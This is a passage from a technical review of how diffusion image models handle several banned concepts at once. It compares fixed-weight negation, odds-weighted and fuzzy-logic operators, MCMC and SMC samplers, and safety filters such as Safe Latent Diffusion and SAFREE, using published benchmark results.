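Alesiani and colleagues compared LoGDiff with a fixed-weight method on coloured digits (CMNIST) and on simple rendered scenes (Shapes3D), whose objects vary in shape, size and colour. The fixed-weight method subtracts a banned concept's push at full strength and averages the two pushes for an OR. The main measure was the conformity score, the percentage of images that a separate classifier judged to satisfy the formula. For each type of query, they generated 100 images for each of 100 formulas.

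| Query | CMNIST: no guidance | CMNIST: fixed weights | CMNIST: LoGDiff | Shapes3D: no guidance | Shapes3D: fixed weights | Shapes3D: LoGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One NOT | 90.0% | 99.5% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| One OR, exclusive | 19.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 21.9% | 63.3% | 94.3% |
| Two AND/OR operators | 28.3% | 76.1% | 93.8% | 21.5% | 67.2% | 88.8% |
| Five AND/OR operators | 48.9% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 33.2% | 57.9% | 87.6% |

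With a single ban on CMNIST, the simpler method broke the ban in 0.5% of images, against 3.5% for LoGDiff, which is supposed to be exact in theory. The exact target would never break it, because digits and colours have definite labels. LoGDiff as tested only approximates its theory, because its posteriors come from a trained classifier and its probability-dependent weights were capped at 3 for numerical stability. Odds of 3 correspond to a posterior of 75%, and above that the correct weight should keep rising. In the example of two exclusive bans, the odds are 4, so the cap would weaken the push.

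The conformity score doesn't measure what happens to permitted images, so the team also measured the entropy of the colour and digit combinations in each batch, which is higher when images are spread more evenly over more combinations. As they raised the guidance strength from 1 to 2.5, fixed-weight negation lost diversity while LoGDiff kept it. On photographs of celebrities, where the bans concerned hair colour and sex, FID was 21.6 without guidance, 23.6 with LoGDiff and 32.9 with fixed weights. LoGDiff also had the higher conformity score there, 80% against 75%. So the fixed-weight method's 99.5% conformity score on digits looks like an example of the failure Takagi and Sugiyama found, in which less leakage came with a worse distribution.

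LoGDiff's large lead on formulas with five operators is weaker evidence about long ban lists than it might seem. The formulas combined AND and OR at random, and each part had only a 5% chance of being negated. A formula with five operators has 11 parts, so about 57% of such formulas would contain no negation. Most of the lead probably comes from OR, where averaging two pushes tends to mix the concepts. When asked for red or yellow, for example, the fixed-weight method sometimes produced orange. The OR rule does matter for bans, since NOT (A OR B) contains an OR, but the experiment didn't test a list of ten or twenty bans.

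### Laws of logic that fixed weights break

The fixed-weight method also gives two answers for the same list, depending on how the user writes it. It subtracts both pushes at full strength for (NOT A) AND (NOT B), but each at half strength for NOT (A OR B). Blohm and Garg (2026) examine such inconsistencies systematically in *Composition of Pretrained Diffusion Models*. The usual operators multiply densities for AND, average them for OR and take a reciprocal for NOT, and they break several laws that people use to rewrite logical sentences.

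One of these laws is that repeating a requirement changes nothing. But under multiplication, "A and A" gives the square of A, so a repeated ban divides by the concept twice. A requirement can be repeated by accident, as when Gaudi and colleagues work out the score for "a 4 that is neither green nor pink" by combining "4 and not green" with "4 and not pink". Their result contains the push towards 4 twice, so adding a second forbidden colour doubles the emphasis on the digit.

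The usual operators also give the same result for a ban on each of two concepts as for a ban on their combination. Blohm and Garg show that "not A and not B" and "not (A and B)" both come out as the base density divided by the product of the two concept densities. A user who wants no dogs and no cats therefore gets the same formula as one who only wants to exclude pictures containing both.

Adding two fixed-weight pushes at full strength divides the base distribution by both posteriors, which can favour an image that probably shows a banned concept. Suppose one image has a 90% chance of being violent and a 1% chance of showing gambling, and another has a 10% chance of each. Division multiplies the first image's probability by 1/(0.9 × 0.01) = 111 and the second's by 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100. It slightly favours the first image because the low chance of gambling more than offsets the high chance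 of violence. Exact conditioning, assuming independence, would multiply the first by 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 and the second by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, favouring the second by a factor of about eight.

Blohm and Garg replace these operators with a family from fuzzy logic, a form of logic in which statements can be partly true. For densities p and q, a reference density b (usually the base distribution) and a sharpness setting r, their Dombi operators are

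- p AND q = (p^−r + q^−r)^(−1/r)
- p OR q = (p^r + q^r)^(1/r)
- NOT p = b² / p.

As r grows, AND approaches the smaller of the two densities and OR approaches the larger. Taking a minimum twice is the same as taking it once, so repetition no longer matters, and the other laws hold too. The score of an AND or OR is a weighted average of its parts' scores, with weights that add up to 1, so the combined score can't grow just because the list gets longer.

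At a finite r, some laws hold only approximately. Repeating a term multiplies the density by 2^(−1/r), which is 0.93 at r = 10 but 0.5 at r = 1. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes this factor if the whole formula is just the repeated term, but inside a longer formula the factor changes the balance between the parts. When r is large, a small change in the densities can switch nearly all the weight from one score to another. Blohm and Garg prove a bound on how fast the weights can fluctuate, and the bound grows with r² and with the squared difference between the scores. They describe the choice of r as a trade-off between accuracy and stability.

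Obeying the laws of logic also doesn't guarantee sampling from the target distribution. The Dombi NOT is still a reciprocal, and with the base distribution as reference it equals division by the posterior, which already failed for a single ban. Joining it to the base distribution with AND helps. In the limit of large r, this multiplies each image's base probability by the smallest of 1 and, for each banned concept, the concept's overall frequency divided by its posterior for that image.

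Images whose posteriors are below average for every banned concept therefore keep their relative frequencies, which plain division does not preserve. But an image that certainly shows a concept found in 10% of base outputs keeps a tenth of its weight, while the exact target would give it zero weight. Blohm and Garg also allow a higher strength for NOT, and setting it to 3 would reduce the image's weight to a thousandth of its original value.

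Whether taking the minimum is suitable also depends on how the bans overlap. Only the strictest ban affects each image, much as if the bans overlapped as fully as possible. This suits a list of synonyms, but for ten mutually exclusive concepts it ignores how small chances of breaking each ban add up.

The most relevant experiment used artificial data with a known answer. Blohm and Garg placed a cluster of points at every corner of a k-dimensional cube, so that each cluster represented one combination of k yes-or-no properties. They then combined k diffusion models, one for each property, covering the clusters that have it. One formula, "exactly one property is true", requires at least one property and forbids every pair of properties, which makes 45 prohibitions when there are ten properties.

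With the Dombi operators, 97% of samples landed in a correct cluster for two properties, 57% for five and 7% for ten. The standard operators scored 0% in all three cases. With ten properties, almost all the misses fell outside every cluster, so an image generator that failed in the same way would produce corrupted pictures rather than leaks. The few successes were spread evenly over the correct clusters. A different formula with over a thousand score terms, most of them mixing positive and negated properties, still reached 89%. The length of the formula was therefore evidently not the main problem, and Blohm and Garg suggest that the many purely negative clauses were.

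### When each concept has its own features

In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) ask which properties of the concepts would make addition work. They study concepts to include, such as several objects in one scene. They call a result a projective composition if it matches each original distribution in the respect that matters for that distribution. For example, if one model puts an object in the lower left corner, the composed images should have the same lower left corners as that model's images.

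Bradley and colleagues' method starts from the score of a background distribution and adds, for each concept, the difference between the concept's score and the background's. They prove that this works with an ordinary diffusion sampler if the distributions have a structure they call factorised conditionals. Each concept must have its own set of coordinates (pixels, for example) that doesn't overlap with the others. It must be possible to produce an image of the concept by drawing a background image and overwriting only that concept's coordinates, independently of the rest. The sets must also be independent of one another in the background.

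Each concept's distribution matches the background's outside the concept's own coordinates, so dividing by the background cancels those parts and leaves a product of factors that share no coordinates. Diffusion adds noise to each coordinate independently, so the factors stay separate at every noise level.

The choice of background can decide whether the method works at all. Bradley and colleagues tried to place up to nine objects in rendered scenes, in three ways:

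| Images of each concept | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One object at a fixed location | Empty scene | Worked for several objects, then degraded |
| One object at a fixed location | One object at a random location | Failed, often with no objects at all |
| One object at a fixed location and up to four elsewhere | One to five objects at random locations | Worked beyond five objects, with artifacts at high numbers |

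The middle row fails because an image with two objects never occurs in that background or in any of the concept distributions, so no product or quotient of them can describe it. In a simplified version with n switches, where each concept turns on one switch, the most likely result of combining all n concepts has every switch set to 1/n instead of 1. In the last row, the random objects make the background behave almost as if each location were filled independently, which is close to what the theorem requires.

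The condition also predicted which colours would combine. Yellow objects differ from the grey background mainly in the image's blue channel. They combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta objects, whose blue channel is distributed like the background's, so yellow and each of these colours use separate coordinates. They failed to combine with red, green, brown and grey objects, whose blue channel is distributed differently from the background's.

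### What the condition would require of prohibitions

Prohibitions avoid the problem in the middle row of the table. Bradley and colleagues note that the unconditional distribution is a justified background when the target is a conditional version of the training distribution. The target of a ban list is always a conditional version of the base distribution, provided that the bans leave some outputs possible. The base distribution is therefore the right background for bans.

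The theorem applies to bans when "the base distribution with only this ban in force" takes the place of each added concept. The base model's features must then divide into mutually independent groups, and each ban must depend on a single group that no other ban uses. If both conditions hold, the bans stay independent given any noisy image, LoGDiff's rule for AND applies at every step, and the sum of the odds-weighted pushes is exact. With fixed weights, each ban would still have the error it has on its own, but the errors of different bans would not interfere with one another.

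A ban on watermarks in a bottom corner and a ban on red skies might come close to meeting this condition. Bans on "violent" and "bloody" content would not, because the two concepts share features. Mutually exclusive concepts can never meet it, because the presence of one rules out the other. For abstract concepts such as a painter's style, the groups would have to consist of features rather than pixels. The formula for finished images still holds then, but an ordinary sampler may not sample correctly from the distribution it describes.

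Checking that the pushes are perpendicular is not enough. Bradley and colleagues show that factorised conditionals imply perpendicular score differences, but the converse is false, because the groups must also be independent in the background. Small violations may also matter more as the list of bans grows. In the scenes with an empty background, objects overlapped or cast shadows on one another, and this did more damage as the number of objects increased. Weak dependencies between bans would probably accumulate in the same way, although the experiment did not test bans.

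An operator could check for dependence by sampling from the base model and counting how often outputs break two bans at once, but this can miss dependence that matters. In the toy model with five pictures, violence and gambling each have a base probability of 10% and never occur together. The probability of breaking neither ban is 0.8, while independence would predict 0.81, so it would take thousands of samples to notice the difference. Yet for a noisy image with a 40% chance of becoming the knife attack and a 40% chance of becoming the poker game, adding the two odds-weighted pushes gives only a third of the push required.

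## If the combined formula is right, does the sampler draw from it?

The sampler can miss the intended distribution even if the combined formula is right for finished images, because it spends nearly all of its steps on noisy images, for which the formula can be wrong. Researchers have tried two main remedies. One takes extra steps at each noise level, and the other runs many samples in parallel and copies the better ones. Both get closer to the intended distribution but take more computing time, and the second runs short of useful samples as the prohibitions remove more of what the model would have drawn.

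### Adding noise before or after combining

Take two prohibitions, and let n1 and n2 be the probabilities that a finished image does not break the first and the second. The target for finished images is the base distribution multiplied by n1 and n2. To reach it, a diffusion sampler needs the score of the noised target at every noise level, which is the score of

p_t(x_t) × E[n1 n2 | x_t].

Here p_t is the noised base distribution, and E[… | x_t] is an average over the finished images that the noisy image x_t could become. A sampler that computes the two pushes separately and adds them follows the score of

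p_t(x_t) × E[n1 | x_t] × E[n2 | x_t].

The average of a product does not generally equal the product of the averages. Du and colleagues identified this mismatch. In the earlier example of violence and gambling, multiplying the averages gives 0.36, but the correct value is 0.2 if the image can't become both. For a finished image there is nothing left to average, so the two expressions agree.

With a single prohibition at λ = 1, there is only one average, so the odds-weighted score is exact at every noise level. At any other strength, there is a mismatch even with one prohibition, because taking a power before averaging gives a different result from taking it afterward, as Takagi and Sugiyama point out.

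A model with only two pictures shows how large the error can get. The pictures are at −1 and +1 on a line, and the model draws them equally often. Half of all judges say the picture at −1 shows the forbidden concept, and none say this about the picture at +1. The table gives the pull towards +1 on a noisy sample halfway between the two pictures, in units of one over the noise variance.

| Strength λ | Share of the harmless picture in the target | Correct pull | Odds-weighted push times λ |
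|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 94.1% | 0.88 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 99.998% | 1.00 | 5.33 |

The correct pull is at most 1, the pull the harmless picture would exert if it were the only one. Multiplying the push by 16 makes it more than five times too strong.

### Extra steps at each noise level

The summed scores define a distribution at each noise level, but these distributions are not the stages of a real diffusion process. An ordinary denoising step therefore does not turn a sample from one into a sample from the next.

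To fix this, Du and colleagues (2023) used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores a distribution through many small random moves. At each noise level, the sampler repeatedly takes a short step along the combined score and adds fresh noise. Given enough small steps, the sample comes to follow the distribution for that level, and the sampler moves on to the next. A simple version repeats the ordinary denoising step several times at the same noise level.

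Finite steps leave some error. A Metropolis correction removes it by comparing the probabilities of the old and new positions and sometimes rejecting the move. The correction requires a network that outputs an energy, but most diffusion networks output only a score. Du and colleagues report that the more sophisticated MCMC samplers can take five times as long as ordinary sampling, and that energy networks double the memory and computation.

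One test used a product of two simple distributions in the plane. The average log-likelihood of the samples under the true product was −6.47 with ordinary sampling and 2.40 with the best MCMC sampler for the same kind of network. A diffusion model trained with more steps, so that it used as much compute as MCMC, reached only −2.92, so finer steps alone did not match MCMC.

On rendered scenes with five objects, ordinary sampling put every object in the right place 57.4% of the time. MCMC raised this to 62.3%, and an energy network with Metropolis correction to 72.7%.

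Only part of the gain from MCMC comes from repairing the mismatch. The extra steps probably also compensate for errors in the networks or in the step size. Du and colleagues also used a classifier to steer an image model towards one class at a time, adding the classifier's gradient at strength 1, where the sum is exact in theory. MCMC still raised a separate measure of whether the images showed the right class from 18.6% to 89.9%.

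None of these measurements involved a prohibition. Du and colleagues showed pictures for a request that included "not sunny", but their formula for NOT divides by the concept's density at a fixed strength, which is wrong even for a single prohibition. An accurate sampler would only bring the output closer to that formula.

### Weighting and copying samples

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) runs many samples, called particles, through the denoising steps together. Each particle has a weight that corrects for the sampler producing particles like it too often or too rarely. From time to time the method resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

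Thornton, Béthune and colleagues (2025) formulate this as a Feynman–Kac model in *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo*. The model combines a random process that proposes each particle's next position, such as ordinary diffusion on the summed scores, with a series of potentials, which are factors that multiply the particles' weights. With suitable potentials, the weights correct for any difference between the distribution the process produces and the intended one.

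The simplest way to express a prohibition in this scheme is with a potential that is 0 for a particle that has left the permitted region and 1 for any other. Thornton and colleagues describe such potentials for simple regions but call them crude, and suggest an energy as a softer alternative.

To combine two models, they need the density of each noisy image under both, so they first train an energy network to reproduce the scores of an existing diffusion model. This reduces image quality somewhat. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the original model had an FID of 2.21 and the energy version 3.01 (lower is better). SMC then recovered the correct product in a two-dimensional example where summing the scores had failed. When they combined "male" and "glasses" on photographs of celebrities, the results had both attributes, but some faces appeared repeatedly because resampling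 had copied them. They leave negation to future work, so this too is only indirect evidence about bans.

SMC can process its particles in parallel, whereas MCMC must take its extra steps one after another. But SMC creates duplicates when it copies particles, a problem MCMC avoids. Thornton and colleagues suggest running MCMC after each round of copying so that identical particles drift apart.

### Learning the posterior during sampling

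Takagi and Sugiyama's PU Steering method applies SMC directly to prohibitions. It aims to sample from the soft target, p(x) × (1 − p(c|x))^λ. At each noise level, the intermediate target is the noised base distribution multiplied by (1 − f_t)^λ_t, where f_t is a classifier's current estimate of the posterior and λ_t rises from 0 in pure noise to λ at the end.

The classifier has to learn while the images are forming. It has examples of the forbidden concept, but none that anybody has labelled as free of it. "PU" stands for positive-unlabelled learning, which gets round this by subtraction. The base distribution is a mixture,

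p(x) = π p(x|c) + (1 − π) p(x|not c),

where π is the share of outputs that show c. Any average over permitted images therefore follows from an average over all images and an average over forbidden ones. The forbidden examples can be reference images supplied by the operator. Alternatively, if the model can already generate the concept, the method reweights its own particles to stand in for them.

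The particles can't directly serve as the unlabelled images, because guidance has been pushing them away from c. Each one therefore carries two weights. Let r be the probability of the particle's latest step under the unmodified model divided by its probability under the guided proposal. The updates are

- base weight: w_base ← w_base × r
- target weight: w_target ← w_target × r × (1 − f_new)^λ_new / (1 − f_old)^λ_old.

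Suppose the guided proposal was twice as likely as the base model to take a certain step, so r is 0.5, and the estimated posterior fell from 0.2 to 0.1 while λ_t stayed at 1. The base weight halves, and the target weight is multiplied by 0.5 × 0.9/0.8 = 0.5625. The base weights make the particles represent the original model when training the classifier. The sampler uses the target weights to choose which particles to copy.

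Each intermediate classifier term cancels when the target-weight updates are multiplied over all steps, because it appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. Only (1 − f)^λ for the finished image remains. Bad intermediate estimates can therefore waste particles, but they do not change the target in the limit of infinitely many particles.

Takagi and Sugiyama prove that averages over the weighted particles converge to those of the target as the numbers of particles and reference images go to infinity. The theorem takes the pretrained model's own finite-step output as the base distribution, so it doesn't assume perfect scores. It does require that:

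- averages over the reference images converge uniformly for all the functions the classifier could learn
- those functions include the true log odds of c
- the functions form a class that a finite number of them can approximate to any accuracy
- the true posterior stays between δ and 1 − δ for some positive δ.

The last condition excludes clear-cut bans, whose posteriors are exactly 0 or 1. An operator could clip the estimates at 0.99, but forbidden images would then keep 1% of their weight at λ = 1. The proof also assumes that some unguided steps are mixed into the proposal to keep the weights bounded, and that the classifier is trained on a separate set of particles. The practical algorithm uses the same particles for training and sampling.

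### How close PU Steering gets

The cleanest test uses 12 clusters and a known target. Takagi and Sugiyama ran 50 trials with random layouts, each with 1,024 samples and 100 steps. Leakage is the average posterior probability of the forbidden condition. The "oracle" follows the target's true score, so its remaining error comes from the finite numbers of steps and samples.

| Method | Leakage | Wasserstein distance from target |
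|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.012 | 1.5 |
| No guidance | 0.253 | 3.6 |
| Fixed negative guidance, strength 0.5 | 0.068 | 9.7 |
| Fixed negative guidance, strength 1 | 0.018 | 20.5 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, strength 1 | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, strength 2 | 0.015 | 3.5 |
| PU Steering | 0.012 | 1.8 |

PU Steering was the only practical method that matched the oracle's leakage while staying close to its distance from the target. Dynamic Negative Guidance at strength 1, which uses the odds-weighted score with an estimated posterior, was slightly nearer the target but leaked four times as much. Its leakage fell from 0.053 at 100 steps to 0.020 at 2,000, compared with 0.011 for the oracle. This fits the theory, since its running estimate of the posterior gets more accurate as the steps get smaller.

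Even here, the implementation departs from the theorem. The share π used in the classifier falls from 0.15 to about 0.02 during sampling, although the true share is 0.25. The classifier separated forbidden points from permitted ones very well, but the direction of its push had a cosine similarity of only about 0.17 with the correct direction (1 would be a perfect match). Much of the improvement probably came from weighting and copying the particles rather than pushing them.

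On CIFAR-10, Takagi and Sugiyama used 128 particles and 200 reference photographs per banned class. The proposal came from Safe Denoiser, an earlier method that pushes the predicted finished image away from the references. The table compares Safe Denoiser alone, at two strengths, with PU Steering at λ = 1.5, built on the weaker setting. Leakage is the share of images that a separate classifier assigned to the banned class.

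| Banned class | Safe Denoiser, 0.3: leakage | FID | Safe Denoiser, 0.5: leakage | FID | PU Steering: leakage | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 4.8% | 20.8 | 3.0% | 46.0 | 3.5% | 24.7 |
| Cat | 7.2% | 20.6 | 6.1% | 44.5 | 5.7% | 25.0 |
| Frog | 2.6% | 41.5 | 0.9% | 93.6 | 2.0% | 49.3 |
| Ship | 3.6% | 23.7 | 1.8% | 55.8 | 2.5% | 27.4 |

PU Steering offers a much better trade-off than pushing harder. But its FID against permitted training photographs still rose as leakage fell, so it did not move closer to the target in every respect.

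The theorem doesn't cover this experiment. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, and in that many dimensions r varied so much that a few particles would have had nearly all the weight. Takagi and Sugiyama therefore set r to 1 in the target weights. They also replaced the PU training rule with a simpler one. With r fixed at 1, the weights no longer correct the bias of Safe Denoiser, and the method works more like a learned filter added to Safe Denoiser.

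With planes, cars, ships and trucks banned together, PU Steering again had lower FID and covered the permitted classes more evenly than Safe Denoiser at comparable leakage. It treated the four classes as one union, with one classifier and one strength. Because the classifier learns during sampling, changing the list of banned classes requires only new reference images. These should contain the banned classes in the same proportions as the base model's output. Equal numbers per class suit CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common, but would misrepresent the mix if one banned concept were common and another rare. No experiment tested several prohibitions with separate classifiers or strengths.

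The largest test used Stable Diffusion with the prompt "a painting of a cafe terrace at night under a starry sky", which often produces Van Gogh's style. Safe Latent Diffusion served as the proposal. With 128 particles and λ = 16, a style detector's average score was 0.235, close to the 0.238 from filtering, and FID against the filtered reference images was 28.1. Both were worse with 64 particles, at 0.276 and 33.5. Fixed negative guidance lowered the style score only at FIDs above 80.

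But the target at λ = 16 is far stricter than "not Van Gogh". An image with a posterior of 10% keeps only 19% of its weight. The filtered reference set, a quarter of the original images, is also a strict target, but the definition of λ doesn't imply that 16 should correspond to it. Takagi and Sugiyama tried a range of strengths, so part of the agreement comes from choosing λ. The test is good evidence that SMC can improve a safety method on a realistic model, but weaker evidence that it samples from the distribution that λ specifies.

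### How bans use up the particles

The usual warning sign in SMC is a low effective sample size (ESS). The ESS is the squared sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Four particles with equal weights have an ESS of 4. If one has a weight of 1 and the other three have weights of 0.1, the ESS is about 1.6, because the first particle dominates any average. This concentration of weight in a few particles is called weight degeneracy.

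Adding bans lowers the effective sample size (ESS) to the extent that they remove more probability mass. Suppose the particles follow the base distribution and the method applies clear-cut bans all at once. Each permitted particle has a weight of 1 and each forbidden one a weight of 0, so the expected ESS is the number of particles times the surviving mass. If each ban independently removes 20% of outputs, 128 particles have an expected ESS of about 102 after one ban, 14 after ten and 1.5 after twenty. A ban that only repeats an earlier one doesn't lower the ESS, provided the method forbids the union of the banned sets. Ten bans on very rare content barely lower it.

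Spreading the bans over many denoising steps lets the method replace lost particles along the way, but the replacements are copies. Later noise separates the copies, though those made near the end remain almost identical. Guidance steers particles away from forbidden regions before the weights eliminate them, but stronger guidance moves r further from 1, which makes the weights uneven again.

Takagi and Sugiyama recorded the effective sample size (ESS) with one banned class and with four, averaging over 80 runs of 128 particles each. Ancestors are the distinct earlier particles from which the final 128 descend.

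| Banned | λ | Lowest ESS | Distinct ancestors | Rounds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | 0.5 | 59.6 | 105.4 | 1.3 |
| Aeroplanes | 1 | 43.9 | 85.2 | 2.9 |
| Aeroplanes | 2 | 37.5 | 66.6 | 4.7 |
| Four vehicles | 0.5 | 72.5 | 121.1 | 0.4 |
| Four vehicles | 1 | 33.2 | 94.0 | 2.3 |
| Four vehicles | 2 | 10.1 | 56.2 | 6.4 |

At λ = 2, the effective sample size (ESS) fell as low as 10 with all four vehicles on the list, compared with 38 with aeroplanes alone. At λ = 0.5, the four-vehicle list did better than aeroplanes alone, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the four-vehicle runs used different classifier inputs and stopped copying earlier.

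Removing vehicles also doesn't fully account for the drop to 10. They make up about 40% of the base model's output, so a perfect one-off filter would leave around 77 of the 128 particles. The rest of the loss probably comes from changes in the classifier's estimates during sampling, which are squared at λ = 2. Setting r to 1 also hides any degeneracy the full weights would have caused.

### When the path itself is the problem

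MCMC and SMC assume that the distributions change gradually from one noise level to the next. Bradley and colleagues show that this assumption can fail even when every distribution being combined is easy to sample.

Their counterexample combines two concepts, each with two narrow clusters of points. The correct composition has four clusters, each with a quarter of the probability, but with any appreciable noise the combined formula strongly favours two of them. When the clusters are about 0.02 wide and between one and two units apart, the formula gives those two 73% of the probability at a noise level of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 99.8% at 0.001. At zero noise, it gives them exactly 50%.

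Almost half of the probability therefore has to move to other clusters in the last instant of sampling. Small MCMC moves can't cross the gap, and SMC has hardly any particles in those clusters to copy. Each original distribution, by contrast, changes smoothly until the end of sampling.

Bradley and colleagues found similar behaviour in images. When they combined a model of red squares with a model of yellow squares, they always got a single yellow square. Predictor-corrector samplers, which add MCMC-style steps to ordinary diffusion, also failed on the rendered objects whose colours had not combined. In one synthetic example where diffusion failed, however, MCMC applied directly at zero noise found the right distribution.

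All of these cases concern wanted concepts, and prohibitions may behave better. The jump arises from ratios of densities, which can grow without limit, whereas a ban multiplies the base distribution by a factor between 0 and 1. That factor is close to its final value once the noise is small compared with the difference between a forbidden image and a permitted one. Fixed-weight subtraction divides by the posterior, so its factor has no such upper limit. Even with the correct factors, a ban that depends on a fine detail, such as one word on a distant sign, could still force a late change, because the sampler settles the rest of the picture before the word becomes legible.

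## What happens when a diffusion model is given several forbidden concepts while it samples?

Most safety tools for image generators combine the whole list of forbidden concepts into a single correction, rather than using odds weights or particles. In the most direct measurements so far, these tools often leaked much more forbidden content with a longer list than with a short one. Much of this leakage seems to come from how the tools combine the concepts, so it may not affect methods that keep the bans separate.

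### One correction for the whole list

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) describes inappropriate content in a single piece of text and uses that text for negative guidance, but sets the guidance strength separately for each number in the predicted noise, targeting those that would lead towards the forbidden content. The standard text contains 20 keywords covering seven categories, including hate, violence, sexual content and illegal activity.

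*SAFREE* (2024) edits the prompt instead. It represents each word as a vector and flags words close in meaning to the forbidden concepts. It removes the part of each flagged vector in the subspace spanned by those concepts, then moves the result back into the space of meanings that the original prompt covers. It leaves all other words unchanged.

Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, tested whether such pooled lists protect as well as a single well-chosen ban. They ran 500 prompts for sexual images and 500 for violent ones through Stable Diffusion 1.5, varying which parts of the keyword list were banned. One detector checked the images from the sexual prompts for nudity, and another checked those from the violent prompts for harmful content. The table shows the share of images flagged under Safe Latent Diffusion.

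| Banned categories | Sexual prompts | Violence prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Banning only the matching category was by far the most effective for both kinds of prompt. Extending the ban to all seven categories raised the rate from 3.2% to 48.8% on sexual prompts and from 6.2% to 13.6% on violent ones. Even for an equal mix of the two kinds of prompt, banning only sexual content would have worked better than the full list, with an average rate of 14.8% rather than 31.2%.

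Xiang and colleagues also conclude that a ban on one harm can amplify another, because the ban on hate raised the rate on sexual prompts from 67.2% to 72.4%. The evidence for this is much weaker. If the two batches of images were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. On violent prompts, both mismatched bans helped, and they helped more together than either did alone.

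They repeated the test with other keywords, with SAFREE and with a newer model. These are the rates on sexual prompts:

| Setting | No ban | Hate | Sexual content | Both | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 category names as keywords | 67.2% | 72.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 42.9% |
| 42 detailed keywords | 67.2% | 67.4% | 2.8% | 28.2% | 25.8% |
| SAFREE | 67.2% | 72.6% | 32.6% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 18.2% |

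The full list was weaker than the matching ban every time, so this result does not depend on one choice of words or one model. The difference varied a lot and was much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3. With the detailed keywords, banning seven categories led to slightly less leakage than banning two, so the number of bans alone doesn't determine the leakage. The apparent amplification by the hate ban disappeared with the detailed keywords and on Stable Diffusion 3.

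### Why the longer list is weaker

Xiang and colleagues attribute the loss to conflict between the pushes away from different categories. They computed each category's push separately and plotted the pushes in three dimensions, where some overlapped and others pointed in opposite directions. The pattern changed from one denoising step to the next. They also used a "retention ratio" to measure how much of each category's push remained in the combined one. On sexual prompts, the ratio for sexual content was notably low.

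These measurements show that the combined push points in a different direction from the category's own push, but they don't establish that the separate pushes cancelled. A plot that reduces thousands of dimensions to three can make unrelated directions look opposed. The retention ratio, by definition, equals the cosine of the angle between the combined push and the category's own. If the sampler added seven equally strong, mutually perpendicular pushes, each would have a ratio of 1/√7, or 0.38, even though the sum contained all of them at full strength.

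The sampler in these tests makes one prediction from a text that contains all the keywords, instead of adding seven separate pushes. The network learned from captions, which usually describe everything in a picture, so it probably treats the list as a description of one image that shows hate, violence, nudity and theft together. A nude portrait has little in common with such an image, so pushing away from that image does little to remove the nudity. This push is closer to excluding images that show all of the concepts, but the correct target would exclude images that show any of them.

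Pooling therefore behaves more like averaging than summing. If the seven pushes were perpendicular, averaging would keep only a seventh of the push away from sexual content, while summing would keep all of it. Odds weighting would do better still, because it gives almost no weight to concepts that are unlikely to appear.

SAFREE's losses also suggest that cancellation isn't the whole explanation. If each keyword adds a direction to the forbidden subspace, the subspace for the full list contains the one for sexual content, so removing the larger subspace should remove at least as much sexual meaning. The extra leakage must then come from another step. The longer list could change which words the method flags, or moving the edited words back into the prompt's own space could restore some of what the method removed.

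The increase in leakage from 3.2% to 48.8% is thus evidence about pooled negative prompts, which is how people normally use the negative prompt box. It does not show that adding separate score terms would fail in the same way, which Xiang and colleagues did not test. Their single-category results do apply to separate terms, because each involves only one term. The ban on sexual content halved the rate on violent prompts, which suggests that the two terms overlap, so adding both at full strength could overcorrect.

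### Steering away from one category at a time

As a remedy, Xiang and colleagues propose choosing one category at each denoising step. The network predicts the noise from each category's keywords alone. The sampler compares each resulting direction with the direction of the user's prompt, picks the category with the highest cosine similarity, and applies Safe Latent Diffusion using only that category's keywords. The SAFREE version picks the category whose subspace contains the largest part of the prompt.

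The experiment used four sets of harmful prompts to test this and 1,000 harmless captions to check image quality. The last column gives FID on those captions, and lower is better.

| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProV2 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 42.2% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 28.2% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, pooled | 12.7% | 25.2% | 15.7% | 7.1% | 52.1 |
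| Safe Latent Diffusion, one category | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 3.9% | 52.0 |
| SAFREE, pooled | 20.0% | 41.5% | 24.2% | 14.2% | 43.8 |
| SAFREE, one category | 18.9% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 11.8% | 46.3 |

Choosing one category reduced leakage on every set, but the largest improvement, from 25.2% to 9.8%, partly reflects an unfortunate choice of keywords. Replacing the keywords with synonyms while still pooling the list lowered leakage to 14.8%, two-thirds of the same improvement. Choosing one category with the synonyms gave 10.6%.

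Choosing the category again at each step also seems to matter. When GPT-4o, a language model, assigned each prompt to a category once before sampling, the rate was 12.3% on T2VSafetyBench but 20.1% on Unsafe Diffusion, where it was worse than pooling. Xiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the fixed choice and partly to prompts that are ambiguous or mix several harms.

The method was not tested separately on prompts that mix two harms, where choosing only one is most questionable. In the earlier example, a half-finished image has a 40% chance of becoming a street fight and a 40% chance of becoming a poker game. Ruling out only the fight would raise the chance of the poker game to 67%. The sampler might then rule out gambling at the next step, and alternating between the two could work if enough steps remain. But a concept that never ranks first never triggers a correction, even if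 it is clearly present.

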